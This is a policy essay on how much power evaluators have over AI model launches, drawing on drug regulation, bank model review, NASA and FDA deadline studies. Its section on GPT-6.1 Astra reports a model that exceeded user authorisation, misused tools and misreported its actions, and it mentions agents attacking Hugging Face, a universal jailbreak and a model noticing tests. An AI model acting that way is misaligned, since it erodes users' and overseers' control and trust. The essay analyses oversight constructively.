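An evaluator with a separate boss, a secure budget and full access to the model may still have no effect on a launch if the people who want it can go ahead anyway. The UK's AI Security Institute was nearly in this position in April 2026, when it tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's refusals across a wide range of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) accepted that the fix might have worked, but argued that such tests are of limited use while companies do not have to listen to the testers.

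### Four kinds of power

Evaluators can have four kinds of power over a launch, which differ in who can override an objection and what record the override leaves.

| Power | What the evaluator can do | Who can override an objection | Record of the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give an opinion before the decision | Whoever decides on the launch, by ignoring it | None, unless the evaluator keeps a copy |
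| Require a written answer | Make the decision-maker respond with reasons | The same decision-maker, after responding | The objection and the signed reply |
| Withhold a signature | Refuse an approval that the launch procedure needs | A more senior executive, who can sign instead or waive the requirement | A waiver or substitute signature, which shows who took responsibility |
| Veto | Stop the launch | Nobody who wants the launch, though a body with no stake in it may hear an appeal | The refusal, and the ruling on any appeal |

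American transport safety relies on a right to a written answer. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot change safety rules itself. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must by law reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. The secretary can still refuse, but the reasons are public, so anyone can read them after a similar accident.

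A rule like this would have required little extra work from OpenAI in April 2025. Someone would have had to write and sign an explanation of why good A/B test results outweighed the testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update. That person might still have launched the update, but OpenAI could then have stated in its post-mortem who made the decision and why.

A required signature is a veto only if no one else can sign instead. If the chief executive can sign a launch form in place of the head of evaluation, the head of evaluation can delay the launch and make the chief executive take responsibility for it, but cannot stop it.

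### Rejecting a batch of medicine

Drug manufacturers give internal evaluators more power than almost any other industry does. Under the US rule 21 CFR 211.22, every manufacturer must have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished products. Before the company releases a batch, the unit must review the production records and make sure that any error was fully investigated. Production staff have no authority to release a batch that the unit has rejected.

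The unit's members are the manufacturer's own employees, so the chief executive could in principle overrule or dismiss them, but doing so is risky. If a company breaks the manufacturing rules, its product is legally "adulterated" even if nothing is wrong with the pills, and the FDA can act against both the company and the individuals responsible.

Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a medicine manufacturer in the European Union cannot lawfully sell a batch until a Qualified Person certifies that it meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer must always have at least one Qualified Person, who needs a relevant degree and practical experience. The Qualified Person records each certification in a register, which must stay available to inspectors for at least five years. The manufacturer can replace the Qualified Person, but must tell the regulator immediately if it does so unexpectedly.

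AI developers could adopt that last requirement without a change in the law by promising to notify their boards and the public whenever they replace their head of evaluation. This would make it harder to remove someone quietly for objecting to a launch.

The quality unit's power also depends on written specifications. A batch fails if its tablets contain too little of the drug, regardless of expected sales. Manufacturers used to avoid failing a batch by repeating the test until it passed, which the FDA calls "testing into compliance". A federal court criticised the practice in a 1993 case against Barr Laboratories, and under current FDA guidance a company should investigate a failing result before discarding it. Evaluators of AI models need the same protection. A head of training who blames a bad result on the wording of the prompts may be right, but should have to show that the wording caused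 it.

Many properties of an AI model have no agreed standard for passing. An evaluator who rejects a model for being too flattering is making a judgement that the training team can reasonably dispute. The quality unit's record in drug manufacturing is also mixed. Its legal authority to reject a batch helps only in companies where the unit uses it, and failures to write down or follow its procedures have been among FDA inspectors' most common findings for years.

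### A signature without influence at JPMorgan

Bank regulators tried to define what makes internal criticism work. The Federal Reserve's guidance SR 11-7, issued jointly with another US bank regulator in 2011, covered the mathematical models that banks use to price assets and measure risk. It asked for "effective challenge" of these models by objective, well-informed people, and based this on three conditions:

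- **Incentives:** the challengers are separate from the model's developers, and their pay rewards good criticism.
- **Competence:** they have the technical skill to find what is wrong.
- **Influence:** they can get something done about it, through formal authority, their standing in the organisation and support from senior managers.

Regulators replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance in April 2026, but the three conditions are still a good test of an evaluation team. The original guidance also let a bank use a model temporarily before reviewers finished checking it, if the bank set a deadline for the review and limited the model's use in the meantime.

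JPMorgan Chase showed within a year how formal authority could fail without the rest. Its Chief Investment Office had built a very large position in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when borrowers default. In January 2012 the position helped push the bank over its limit for value at risk, an estimate of the most it should expect to lose on all but its worst days. The office was developing a new value-at-risk model, which the bank's Model Review Group had to approve.

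The group noticed that the model ran on a series of spreadsheets and that staff copied data between them by hand, which it described as error-prone. It approved the model anyway at the end of January, on condition that the office automate the process. The office's reported value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million.

Nobody checked whether the office had automated anything. JPMorgan discovered only later that one spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably made the market look about half as volatile as it was. The bank withdrew the model in May and lost about $6 billion on the position. The traders' bets caused the loss, but the faulty model understated the risk while they were placing them.

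The bank's own inquiry, published in January 2013, found some evidence that the Model Review Group had hurried because of pressure from the investment office and had been more willing to overlook the model's flaws. The group had also required only limited testing of the model against past data. The reviewers had the formal power to withhold a signature that the office needed, but they seem to have lacked the standing to use it against an important part of the bank that was over its risk limit and wanted the lower number.

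An AI evaluator could easily make the mistake of approving a launch on conditions that the developer never meets. On the day before a launch, approval with a list of things to fix looks like a sensible compromise, but once the model is public, the training team has other work to do. A conditional approval should therefore expire on a fixed date. If the developer has not met the conditions by then, it should withdraw the model or restrict its use.

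### Overruling the statisticians on Aduhelm

Sometimes the people in charge have good reasons to overrule their evaluators. The FDA's approval of Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm is a disputed example. Biogen had run two large trials of the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. Fuller data later showed that patients on the high dose in one trial declined 22 per cent more slowly than those on a placebo, but the other trial showed no benefit.

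The FDA's statistical reviewer concluded that the evidence did not establish that the drug worked, and the agency's biostatistics office supported him. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. Senior officials approved the drug in June 2021 anyway.

The officials used accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market if it changes a biological measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit for patients. Aduhelm clearly removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The officials had to consider whether patients with a fatal disease and few options should wait years for certainty, which is a wider question than the statistician's. They also required Biogen to run another trial.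 Two similar antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, later slowed decline in trials, so the officials' reasoning about amyloid now looks stronger than it did in 2021.

Their critics also had strong arguments. The trial that failed deserved as much weight as the one that succeeded. About 40 per cent of patients on the high dose had swelling or bleeding in the brain, though many had no symptoms. The FDA had told its advisers that it was not treating a reduction in amyloid as a substitute for evidence of benefit, but then approved the drug because it reduced amyloid, without consulting them again. Three advisers resigned. In 2022, congressional investigators reported that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen and had failed to document some of the contacts. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended the follow-up trial before it could show whether Aduhelm worked.

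Outsiders can judge the FDA's decision because the agency published the statistical review along with the memos of the officials who overruled it. AI developers rarely provide anything comparable. A system card presents the company's conclusion, and readers usually don't find out if an evaluator disagreed. Anthropic came closer in 2025 when it published its internal stress-testing team's review of the company's sabotage report. Other developers could add to each system card a signed statement from the lead evaluator agreeing or disagreeing with the decision to launch.

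### Decision paths at AI companies

The three largest developers of frontier models have published rules on who decides when a model might cause severe harm.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | What the board can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 framework) | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | Reverse the decision; its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release |
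| Anthropic (version 2.2 of its policy, 2025) | Staff who report on the model's capabilities and safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | See the decision and the reports before the company goes ahead |
| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | Staff who prepare a safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable | A governance council, such as the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council | The framework gives Alphabet's board no specific role |

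OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise on a launch. It has more power over threat models, the descriptions of how a model could lead to severe harm. METR's comparison of company policies quotes a rule that the group "reviews and approves" them. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, so the group may need to contradict the people who appointed it.

The public may learn little about the advice of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. In February 2026, a watchdog organisation accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only to models that could work autonomously over long periods. According to Fortune (2026), a spokesperson said that indirect tests had found no such ability and that internal experts, including the Safety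 Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The company also admitted that it could not measure the ability definitively. The group may have judged the model correctly, but the public learned its view from the company. If the group had published its own reasons, outsiders could have seen how confident it was.

The Safety and Security Committee has much more formal power. When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, it agreed with state attorneys general that the committee could halt a release even if the model met the framework's risk thresholds. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings. The committee's power is close to a veto, but its members are part-time directors who depend on others to tell them that something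 is wrong. In a November 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release.

It is also unclear how often launch decisions will reach the Safety Advisory Group. In its November 2026 account of how it manages risk, OpenAI wrote that safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, under the oversight of the board's committee. If the group sees only the cases sent to it, whoever selects them has a good deal of power over the outcome.

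Anthropic could not launch a model without the approval of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who also advised on launches. Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether the safeguards were good enough. They then had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that can appoint some of its directors. In 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan meets SR 11-7's standards for competence and influence, but his incentives are more doubtful, since he helps lead the research he has to judge and owns part of the company.

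Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. The new policy keeps the officer but drops a promise to stop development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An evaluator can therefore show that a safeguard is inadequate and Anthropic can still continue development because a rival is close behind. Anthropic has a reasonable case that a pause by one company may achieve little if others carry on. But the decision now rests on executives' strategic judgment rather than on evaluators' findings about whether the safeguards work.

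Google DeepMind's framework requires more agreement before a launch. A model that reaches one of the company's critical capability levels cannot become generally available until a governance council has accepted its safety case. The councils consist of senior people at the company. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has led the AGI Safety Council, and the chief operating officer has co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Requiring a council's approval makes it harder for one enthusiastic executive to force a launch. The evaluators who wrote the hidden test questions have no vote unless they also sit on a council.

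These procedures apply mainly to severe risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research. None of them would clearly have applied to the GPT-4o update. For everyday faults, the evaluators' power depends on launch rules that companies seldom publish. According to METR's comparison, Amazon's policy makes the development team responsible for applying safeguards to a model that crosses a dangerous threshold. This makes engineering sense, provided someone else decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

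Outside evaluators have even less authority. The Frontier Model Forum wants their recommendations to "meaningfully inform developer decision-making", which amounts to an advisory role. One type of assessment it describes, the holistic review, could support a stronger role. In this review, an outsider checks whether the evidence justifies the developer's conclusion that a model is safe, looking for unstated assumptions and contrary findings that the developer dismissed. A developer could promise to answer each criticism in writing before launch, and would keep the final decision.

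### The joint board with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve OpenAI's most capable models before either company released them. With members from both companies, the board should be harder for one chief executive to control, but several people have claimed that one of the companies bypassed it.

The best-supported claim is that Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times about the tests in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used the model. It later confirmed that a small number of users had received results from an early version, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

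The claims about OpenAI are harder to settle. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey reports that Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. When the director Helen Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one. Hagey also reports that Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department did not think GPT-4 Turbo needed the board's review. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who was unsure where Altman had got that impression.

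Toner and other directors dismissed Altman in 2023, and she lost her seat after he returned. Murati later left to start a rival company, so neither woman is a neutral witness. A misunderstanding is also possible, because the rules on which changes needed approval may have been vague. But the dispute over the three changes could hardly have arisen if every launch had required a certificate in a shared register. A European drug company that claimed approval for three batches would need three entries in such a register.

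### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision. Developers often delay models, but they rarely abandon a finished one for safety reasons and say so publicly.

OpenAI had designed GPT-6.1 Astra to work for longer without help. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without checking first, or tried to use external tools in unsafe ways, which seems to be a related fault. It also sometimes misreported what it had done. The Free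 Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which Jain did not identify.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The article quotes Jain: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." OpenAI gave up measurable gains to keep the promise it had made after the GPT-4o update to block launches over deception.

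It is less clear that the evaluators had any authority of their own. The press reports attributed the decision to OpenAI as a whole and did not mention a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group or a ruling by the board's committee. Jain's public role suggests that the safety staff had influence, but it does not show what would have happened if Altman had wanted to go ahead.

Altman had several reasons to agree with the safety staff. He had just endorsed a slower pace of development, OpenAI had paused some training the week before, and the attack on Hugging Face had brought months of scrutiny. OpenAI also stood to lose fairly little from the delay because it had other new models to offer. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had added two other models to the GPT-6 family the previous week and said that more would follow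 soon.

The earlier GPT-6 Astra shows how a published rule changes a launch decision. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI paused some of the work on that model in August because it might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, perhaps the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model over cyber risks. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, at which the Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI released the model two days later and described the added protections in its *Safety overview* (2026).

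GPT-6 Astra reached the most serious level in the framework, which delayed its launch but did not stop it. GPT-6.1 Astra failed a standard that OpenAI has not published. Both decisions may have been right, since a safeguard can block dangerous requests from users more easily than it can make a deceptive model honest. But outsiders can check only the first decision against a written rule. In risk management, according to Ziosi and colleagues, an organisation usually sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses anything. If OpenAI had published its minimum scores for staying within scope and for honest reporting, it would find it much harder to quietly launch a later model that missed them.

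For these reasons, the decision is better evidence that executives used their discretion responsibly than that evaluators can stop a launch. Evidence of that authority would be a launch that executives wanted and evaluators stopped. In the known case of open disagreement at OpenAI, the company launched the GPT-4o update over testers' objections.

The decision also covered only the public release. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company too, but holds models to "an extremely high bar" when it ships them to users. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that OpenAI may use the underlying model for further training. METR found that eight of the twelve company policies set conditions for halting development. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any launch decision, so an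 evaluator who could stop a release but had no say over internal use could not have prevented the attack.

California's attorney general made a similar complaint when he sued OpenAI in November. He alleged that it had developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and made deceptive promises about safety, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. The allegations are a reason to be somewhat wary of OpenAI's own account of why it shelved a model, even though shelving it was a cautious decision.

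### The case against a veto

The most common objection to a veto is that evaluators will use it too often. People blame an evaluator for approving a harmful model, but hardly anyone notices the benefits lost when a good model isn't released. Drug regulators have long faced this criticism. In a 2019 study, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving useless drugs against the harm of rejecting good ones. They found the FDA's usual statistical standard much too strict for the deadliest diseases, such as pancreatic cancer, where patients have little to lose from trying a drug that may not work.

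Even a skilled evaluator will raise many false alarms if serious faults are rare. Suppose that 5 of every 100 release candidates have a serious fault, and that an evaluator catches 90 per cent of the faulty ones but also objects to 10 per cent of the sound ones. The evaluator would stop about 14 launches, including 9 or 10 of sound models. If each stop delayed a launch by two weeks, the company would lose about six weeks for every real fault caught, including the two weeks spent on the faulty model itself. That much delay is justified if the fault is encouraging users' delusions, but not if it is using too many exclamation marks.

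A developer can limit the drawbacks of a veto by making it temporary. The lead evaluator could hold any launch for two weeks, after which it would go ahead unless a board committee extended the hold. The evaluator would not have to prove the case immediately, and an unreasonable objection would expire on its own. The committee would need to be willing to meet at short notice and hear directly from the evaluator, much as NASA's engineers can appeal to officials above their project managers.

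Another objection is that a veto blurs responsibility. If evaluators have the final say, the training team may start to treat safety as somebody else's job, and executives can defend a bad launch by pointing out that the evaluators approved it. Executives can also use this defense when evaluators have no veto. OpenAI cited the Safety Advisory Group's opinion to defend GPT-5.3-Codex, although that group could only advise.

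Separate signatures would solve most of this problem. The head of training would certify that the team had disclosed every fault it knew about, the lead evaluator would certify what the tests found, and the chief executive would sign the decision to launch. If the model then caused harm, investigators could see whether someone had hidden a fault, missed it or accepted it. The company could not launch the model without the evaluator's approval, but the chief executive would still decide whether to launch it.

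The best-supported objection to a veto is that evaluators will avoid using it. Stopping a launch that hundreds of colleagues have worked on for months is an extreme step, and an evaluator who does so mistakenly may not be believed next time. JPMorgan's reviewers had the power to refuse but chose to approve with conditions. A veto may even reduce an evaluator's influence if colleagues stop sharing doubts with someone who could cancel their work.

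Toyota's factories deal with this reluctance by making stops small and routine. A worker who notices a fault pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. The line stops only if they cannot fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the work area. Pulling the cord is a normal part of the job, so it takes no unusual courage. An AI developer could similarly let any evaluator pause a release candidate for a day to examine an odd result, and keep the longer hold for serious disputes.

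If a launch goes ahead unless somebody objects, a hesitant evaluator allows it by staying silent. European drug rules set the opposite default, holding each batch until a Qualified Person has certified it. Under a similar rule for AI models, an unsure evaluator would only have to say that the evaluation was unfinished, which is much easier than accusing colleagues of building something dangerous.

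## Protecting evaluation from the release schedule

Evaluators who can hold a launch by reporting that tests are unfinished can use that power only if the launch date can move. By the time testing starts, the company may have briefed customers, booked a launch event and told its sales staff what to promise, so anyone who wants more time has to explain why. Testing can then get worse without anyone breaking a rule. Evaluators take fewer samples, the company ships the last fix without retesting it, and the slowest results arrive after the launch decision.

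### What four lost days do to a test

Suppose a chatbot has a fault that appears in 1 of every 2,000 conversations, such as telling a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine. If each test conversation has the same chance p of showing the fault, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An evaluation team that can grade 1,000 conversations a day would get these results:

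| Days of testing | Conversations graded | Chance of seeing the fault at least once | Chance of seeing it at least three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 63% | 8% |
| 6 | 6,000 | 95% | 58% |
| 13 | 13,000 | Over 99% | 96% |

Cutting the test from six days to two raises the chance of missing the fault from 5 per cent to 37 per cent. The last column matters because people can easily dismiss a single odd answer as noise, especially the day before a launch. Three similar answers are much harder to dismiss, but a two-day test will rarely produce them.

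Evaluators may truthfully report that they saw no dangerous medical advice whether they tested 6,000 conversations or only 2,000. But 6,000 clean conversations rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a fault more common than 1 in 2,000, while 2,000 rule out only one more common than about 1 in 670. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, a fault at the rate of 1 in 2,000 would affect 250,000 conversations a week. A launch report should therefore give the number of conversations behind every clean result.

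The formula overstates the chance that a real test will catch a fault. It assumes that graders notice every fault they see. If they miss one in five, the two-day figure falls from 63 to 55 per cent. It also assumes that the test conversations are independent and resemble what users do. Six thousand conversations built from 50 templates contain much less information than 6,000 different ones.

Evaluators can do much better than the formula if they know where to look. If the fault appears in 1 of 50 conversations with users who mention side effects, 150 such conversations would give a 95 per cent chance of finding it. But someone has to think of testing for side effects first, and a team with two days will mostly run the tests it already has.

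Fixing a fault also takes time. If the evaluators find it on day four, engineers take two days to correct it, and the launch is at the end of day seven, one day remains to test the new version. The first four days of results describe a version that nobody will release. Even if the correction did nothing, 1,000 new conversations would show no sign of the fault about 61 per cent of the time. The evaluators would also replay the prompts that exposed the fault, which is a good test of the correction but does not show whether it broke something else.

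A tight release schedule affects the slowest tests most because they finish last. Specialists need time to judge answers about biology, and red teamers need time to try new attacks after their first ideas fail. If the launch meeting takes place before they finish, the people deciding will have little more than automated scores. An evaluator who asks for three more days must then justify the request to people trying to meet a deadline, even though the best justification would be findings the evaluator doesn't have yet.

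### Schedule pressure on the space shuttle

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam from its fuel tank struck the left wing. NASA engineers asked for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but managers did not pursue the requests. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later wrote that the engineers, who needed the pictures as proof, had found themselves "having to prove that the situation was unsafe", when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe.

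According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* (2003), the board named schedule pressure among the causes of the Columbia accident, along with politics, budgets and complacent managers. NASA had promised to launch the Node 2 section of the International Space Station in early 2004, and managers gave out a screensaver that counted down to the date. When foam hit another part of the shuttle on a flight in October 2002, managers did not class it as an anomaly that they had to resolve before flying again. They asked for an analysis, but its due date slipped until after Columbia's launch.

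NASA's managers seem not to have noticed the pressure they were creating. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the Columbia investigation board, said that every manager denied any schedule pressure and every worker reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). An AI company's board that wants to know whether testing was rushed should therefore ask the testers.

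The shuttle programme could waive its own technical requirements. The accident board wanted to move that power to a new technical authority, which would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Spaceflight Now quotes the condition that this authority "should have no connection to or responsibility for schedule and program cost". The authority would stay inside NASA, but one board member explained at a briefing transcribed by SpaceRef that it needed to be separate from the programme that had to get things built by a certain date.

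NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists in particular systems and disciplines. Within about two years, the agency had moved much of it to the engineering directors at its centres. NASA now has three chains of authority, for engineering, safety and crew health, which run to headquarters outside the programmes. Anyone in these chains who disagrees with a project manager can appeal as far as NASA's administrator.

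The first hard test came in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the Columbia accident. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching Discovery until the agency had redesigned some foam on its tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because a delay would have crowded the remaining flights into less time before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. Because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not appeal, and Discovery returned safely.

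The schedule still influenced the decision under this arrangement, but everyone knew who had objected and who had accepted the risk. The arrangement worked better in 2009, when engineers could not agree whether a space shuttle flight was safe after a valve had broken on the previous one. A review in February, after the original launch date had passed, lasted nearly 14 hours and ended without approval. Discovery flew in mid-March, after more tests.

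All 22 shuttle flights after the Columbia accident landed safely, but this is only weak evidence for the reforms. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and by the detection formula, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about two in three if the danger had stayed the same. The recorded disagreements are better evidence than the safe landings.

A separate technical authority also does not remove other sources of pressure. In 2024, thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the space station, and NASA brought the capsule back to Earth without them. When the agency published its investigation in February 2026, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry crews had influenced engineering decisions.

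### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Accidents like Columbia are too rare to show whether deadlines usually make decisions worse, but the FDA has made hundreds of decisions under known deadlines. Under a 1992 law, drug companies began paying fees to help fund reviews, and in return the agency agreed to complete about nine in ten of them on time. The limit was six months for important new drugs and 12 months, later cut to ten, for most others. Missing the targets could have cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in staff funding.

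The deadlines clearly affected the timing of the agency's decisions. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline had passed, the chance had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before the law introduced the deadlines.

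Researchers have long disputed whether the decisions also got worse. The dispute began with *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), in which Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline with drugs approved at other times. The near-deadline drugs had 5.5 times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons. They also had 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, and 3.3 times the odds that the manufacturer would discontinue one of their forms, such as a particular tablet. According to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, the near-deadline drugs included the painkiller Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attacks.

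Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug reviews, answered that the agency "won't approve a drug if we are not ready" and that it could always refuse. The FDA also found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted some but said that the agency's records contained errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* reported that, in his corrected figures, the 88 near-deadline drugs had a 15 per cent chance of a severe safety problem, against about 5 per cent for the rest. But 15 per cent of 88 is only about 13 drugs, so a few wrong dates could change the result considerably.

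The 2012 paper repeated the analysis with 337 drugs and statistical controls for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. The odds ratio was 3.27 for black-box warnings and 6.92 for safety withdrawals. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that this analysis also contained errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. They reported that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant once they corrected for both. Two of the three had signed the FDA's first rebuttal, so each side was defending its own earlier work.

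The most obvious alternative explanation is that the drugs approved near the deadline were harder cases. Reviewers approve a straightforward drug early and argue about a worrying one until the last week, so the worrying drugs would cluster at the deadline even if nobody rushed. Later data fit both explanations. Among 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, those approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems, after adjustment for other factors. Those approved in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others, so a quick review is evidently not dangerous in itself, perhaps because the easy drugs get the quick reviews.

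More time might not have helped. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) found that most of the easily counted information in a review does not predict later safety problems, and suggested that reviewers may be unable to foresee them. This finding applies less to the factors reviewers weigh without counting, which a hurried reviewer is also most likely to skip.

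Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoided the hard-cases problem by studying dates with no official role in drug approval. December accounted for 15 per cent of approvals in the United States and 21 per cent across Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, compared with the roughly 8 per cent expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, but only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year, but only in Asia. Drugs approved in December later had about 20 per cent more reports of harmful effects.

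Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications for a December decision. Cohen and colleagues think regulators were rushing to finish pending work before the year ended. They suggest that haste leads to approval rather than rejection because everyone can count approvals immediately, while the harm from a bad one may take years to appear. An AI company has the same imbalance, since a missed launch is obvious on the day. The researchers could not measure what patients gained from the faster approvals, so they do not claim that the rush did more harm than good.

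These studies make it likely that decisions made just before a deadline are somewhat worse, though nobody has established by how much. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of a review, when the agency and the company settle the warnings on the label and the plans for managing risks. AI developers also settle the final safeguards, the limits on use and the text of the system card in the last days before release, because all of these depend on test results.

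### How long AI evaluators have had

Testers had six months with GPT-4 but much less time with GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. In July, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. Leaders had already set the launch date, and staff received invitations to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

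The Wall Street Journal later put the testing time at nine days and reported that a fuller analysis, done after the launch, found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. The system card, published in August, placed the model's persuasiveness just inside the "medium" category, and OpenAI's rules allowed it to release models in that category. OpenAI would therefore probably have launched GPT-4o anyway, but it made the decision before it had the result, which could have been worse.

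In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers of OpenAI's newest models had only days to test them. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM quoted one current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities had emerged only two months into testing. A team with a week would have missed them unless it found them much faster.

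METR published its evaluation of one of those models, o3, the same month. It said it had done the work "in a relatively short time" with only simple software to help the model act as an agent, and expected that more effort would draw out higher performance. Its scores were therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what o3 could do.

The 2026 record is mixed. Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and a second on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn much, and it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic's own staff were also short of time, and used the model to help debug the tests they were running on it. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly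 test the final version of GPT-5.5.

There was more time with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released nearly four weeks after warning about its cyber abilities. The embedded evaluators who arrived at OpenAI that autumn have even more time, but OpenAI does not have to delay a launch for them.

These periods measure different things, so they don't form a clear trend. The six months for GPT-4 included work to make the model safer, the week in 2024 covered one set of tests, and the twelve days in 2026 applied to one outside group. Developers seldom publish how long their own evaluators had with the released version. Each system card could include this in one line by giving the dates when evaluators received the final version and when the developer decided to launch it.

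OpenAI's main answer in 2025 was that automation had made its tests quicker. The framework it revised that April distinguishes automated "scalable evaluations" from slower "deep dives" that can involve human experts. Automation works well for counting a known fault. A system that grades 100,000 conversations a day can grade 6,000 in less than an hour and a half. But automation speeds up only the tests that somebody has already written, and OpenAI's launch process had none for sycophancy when the company updated GPT-4o.

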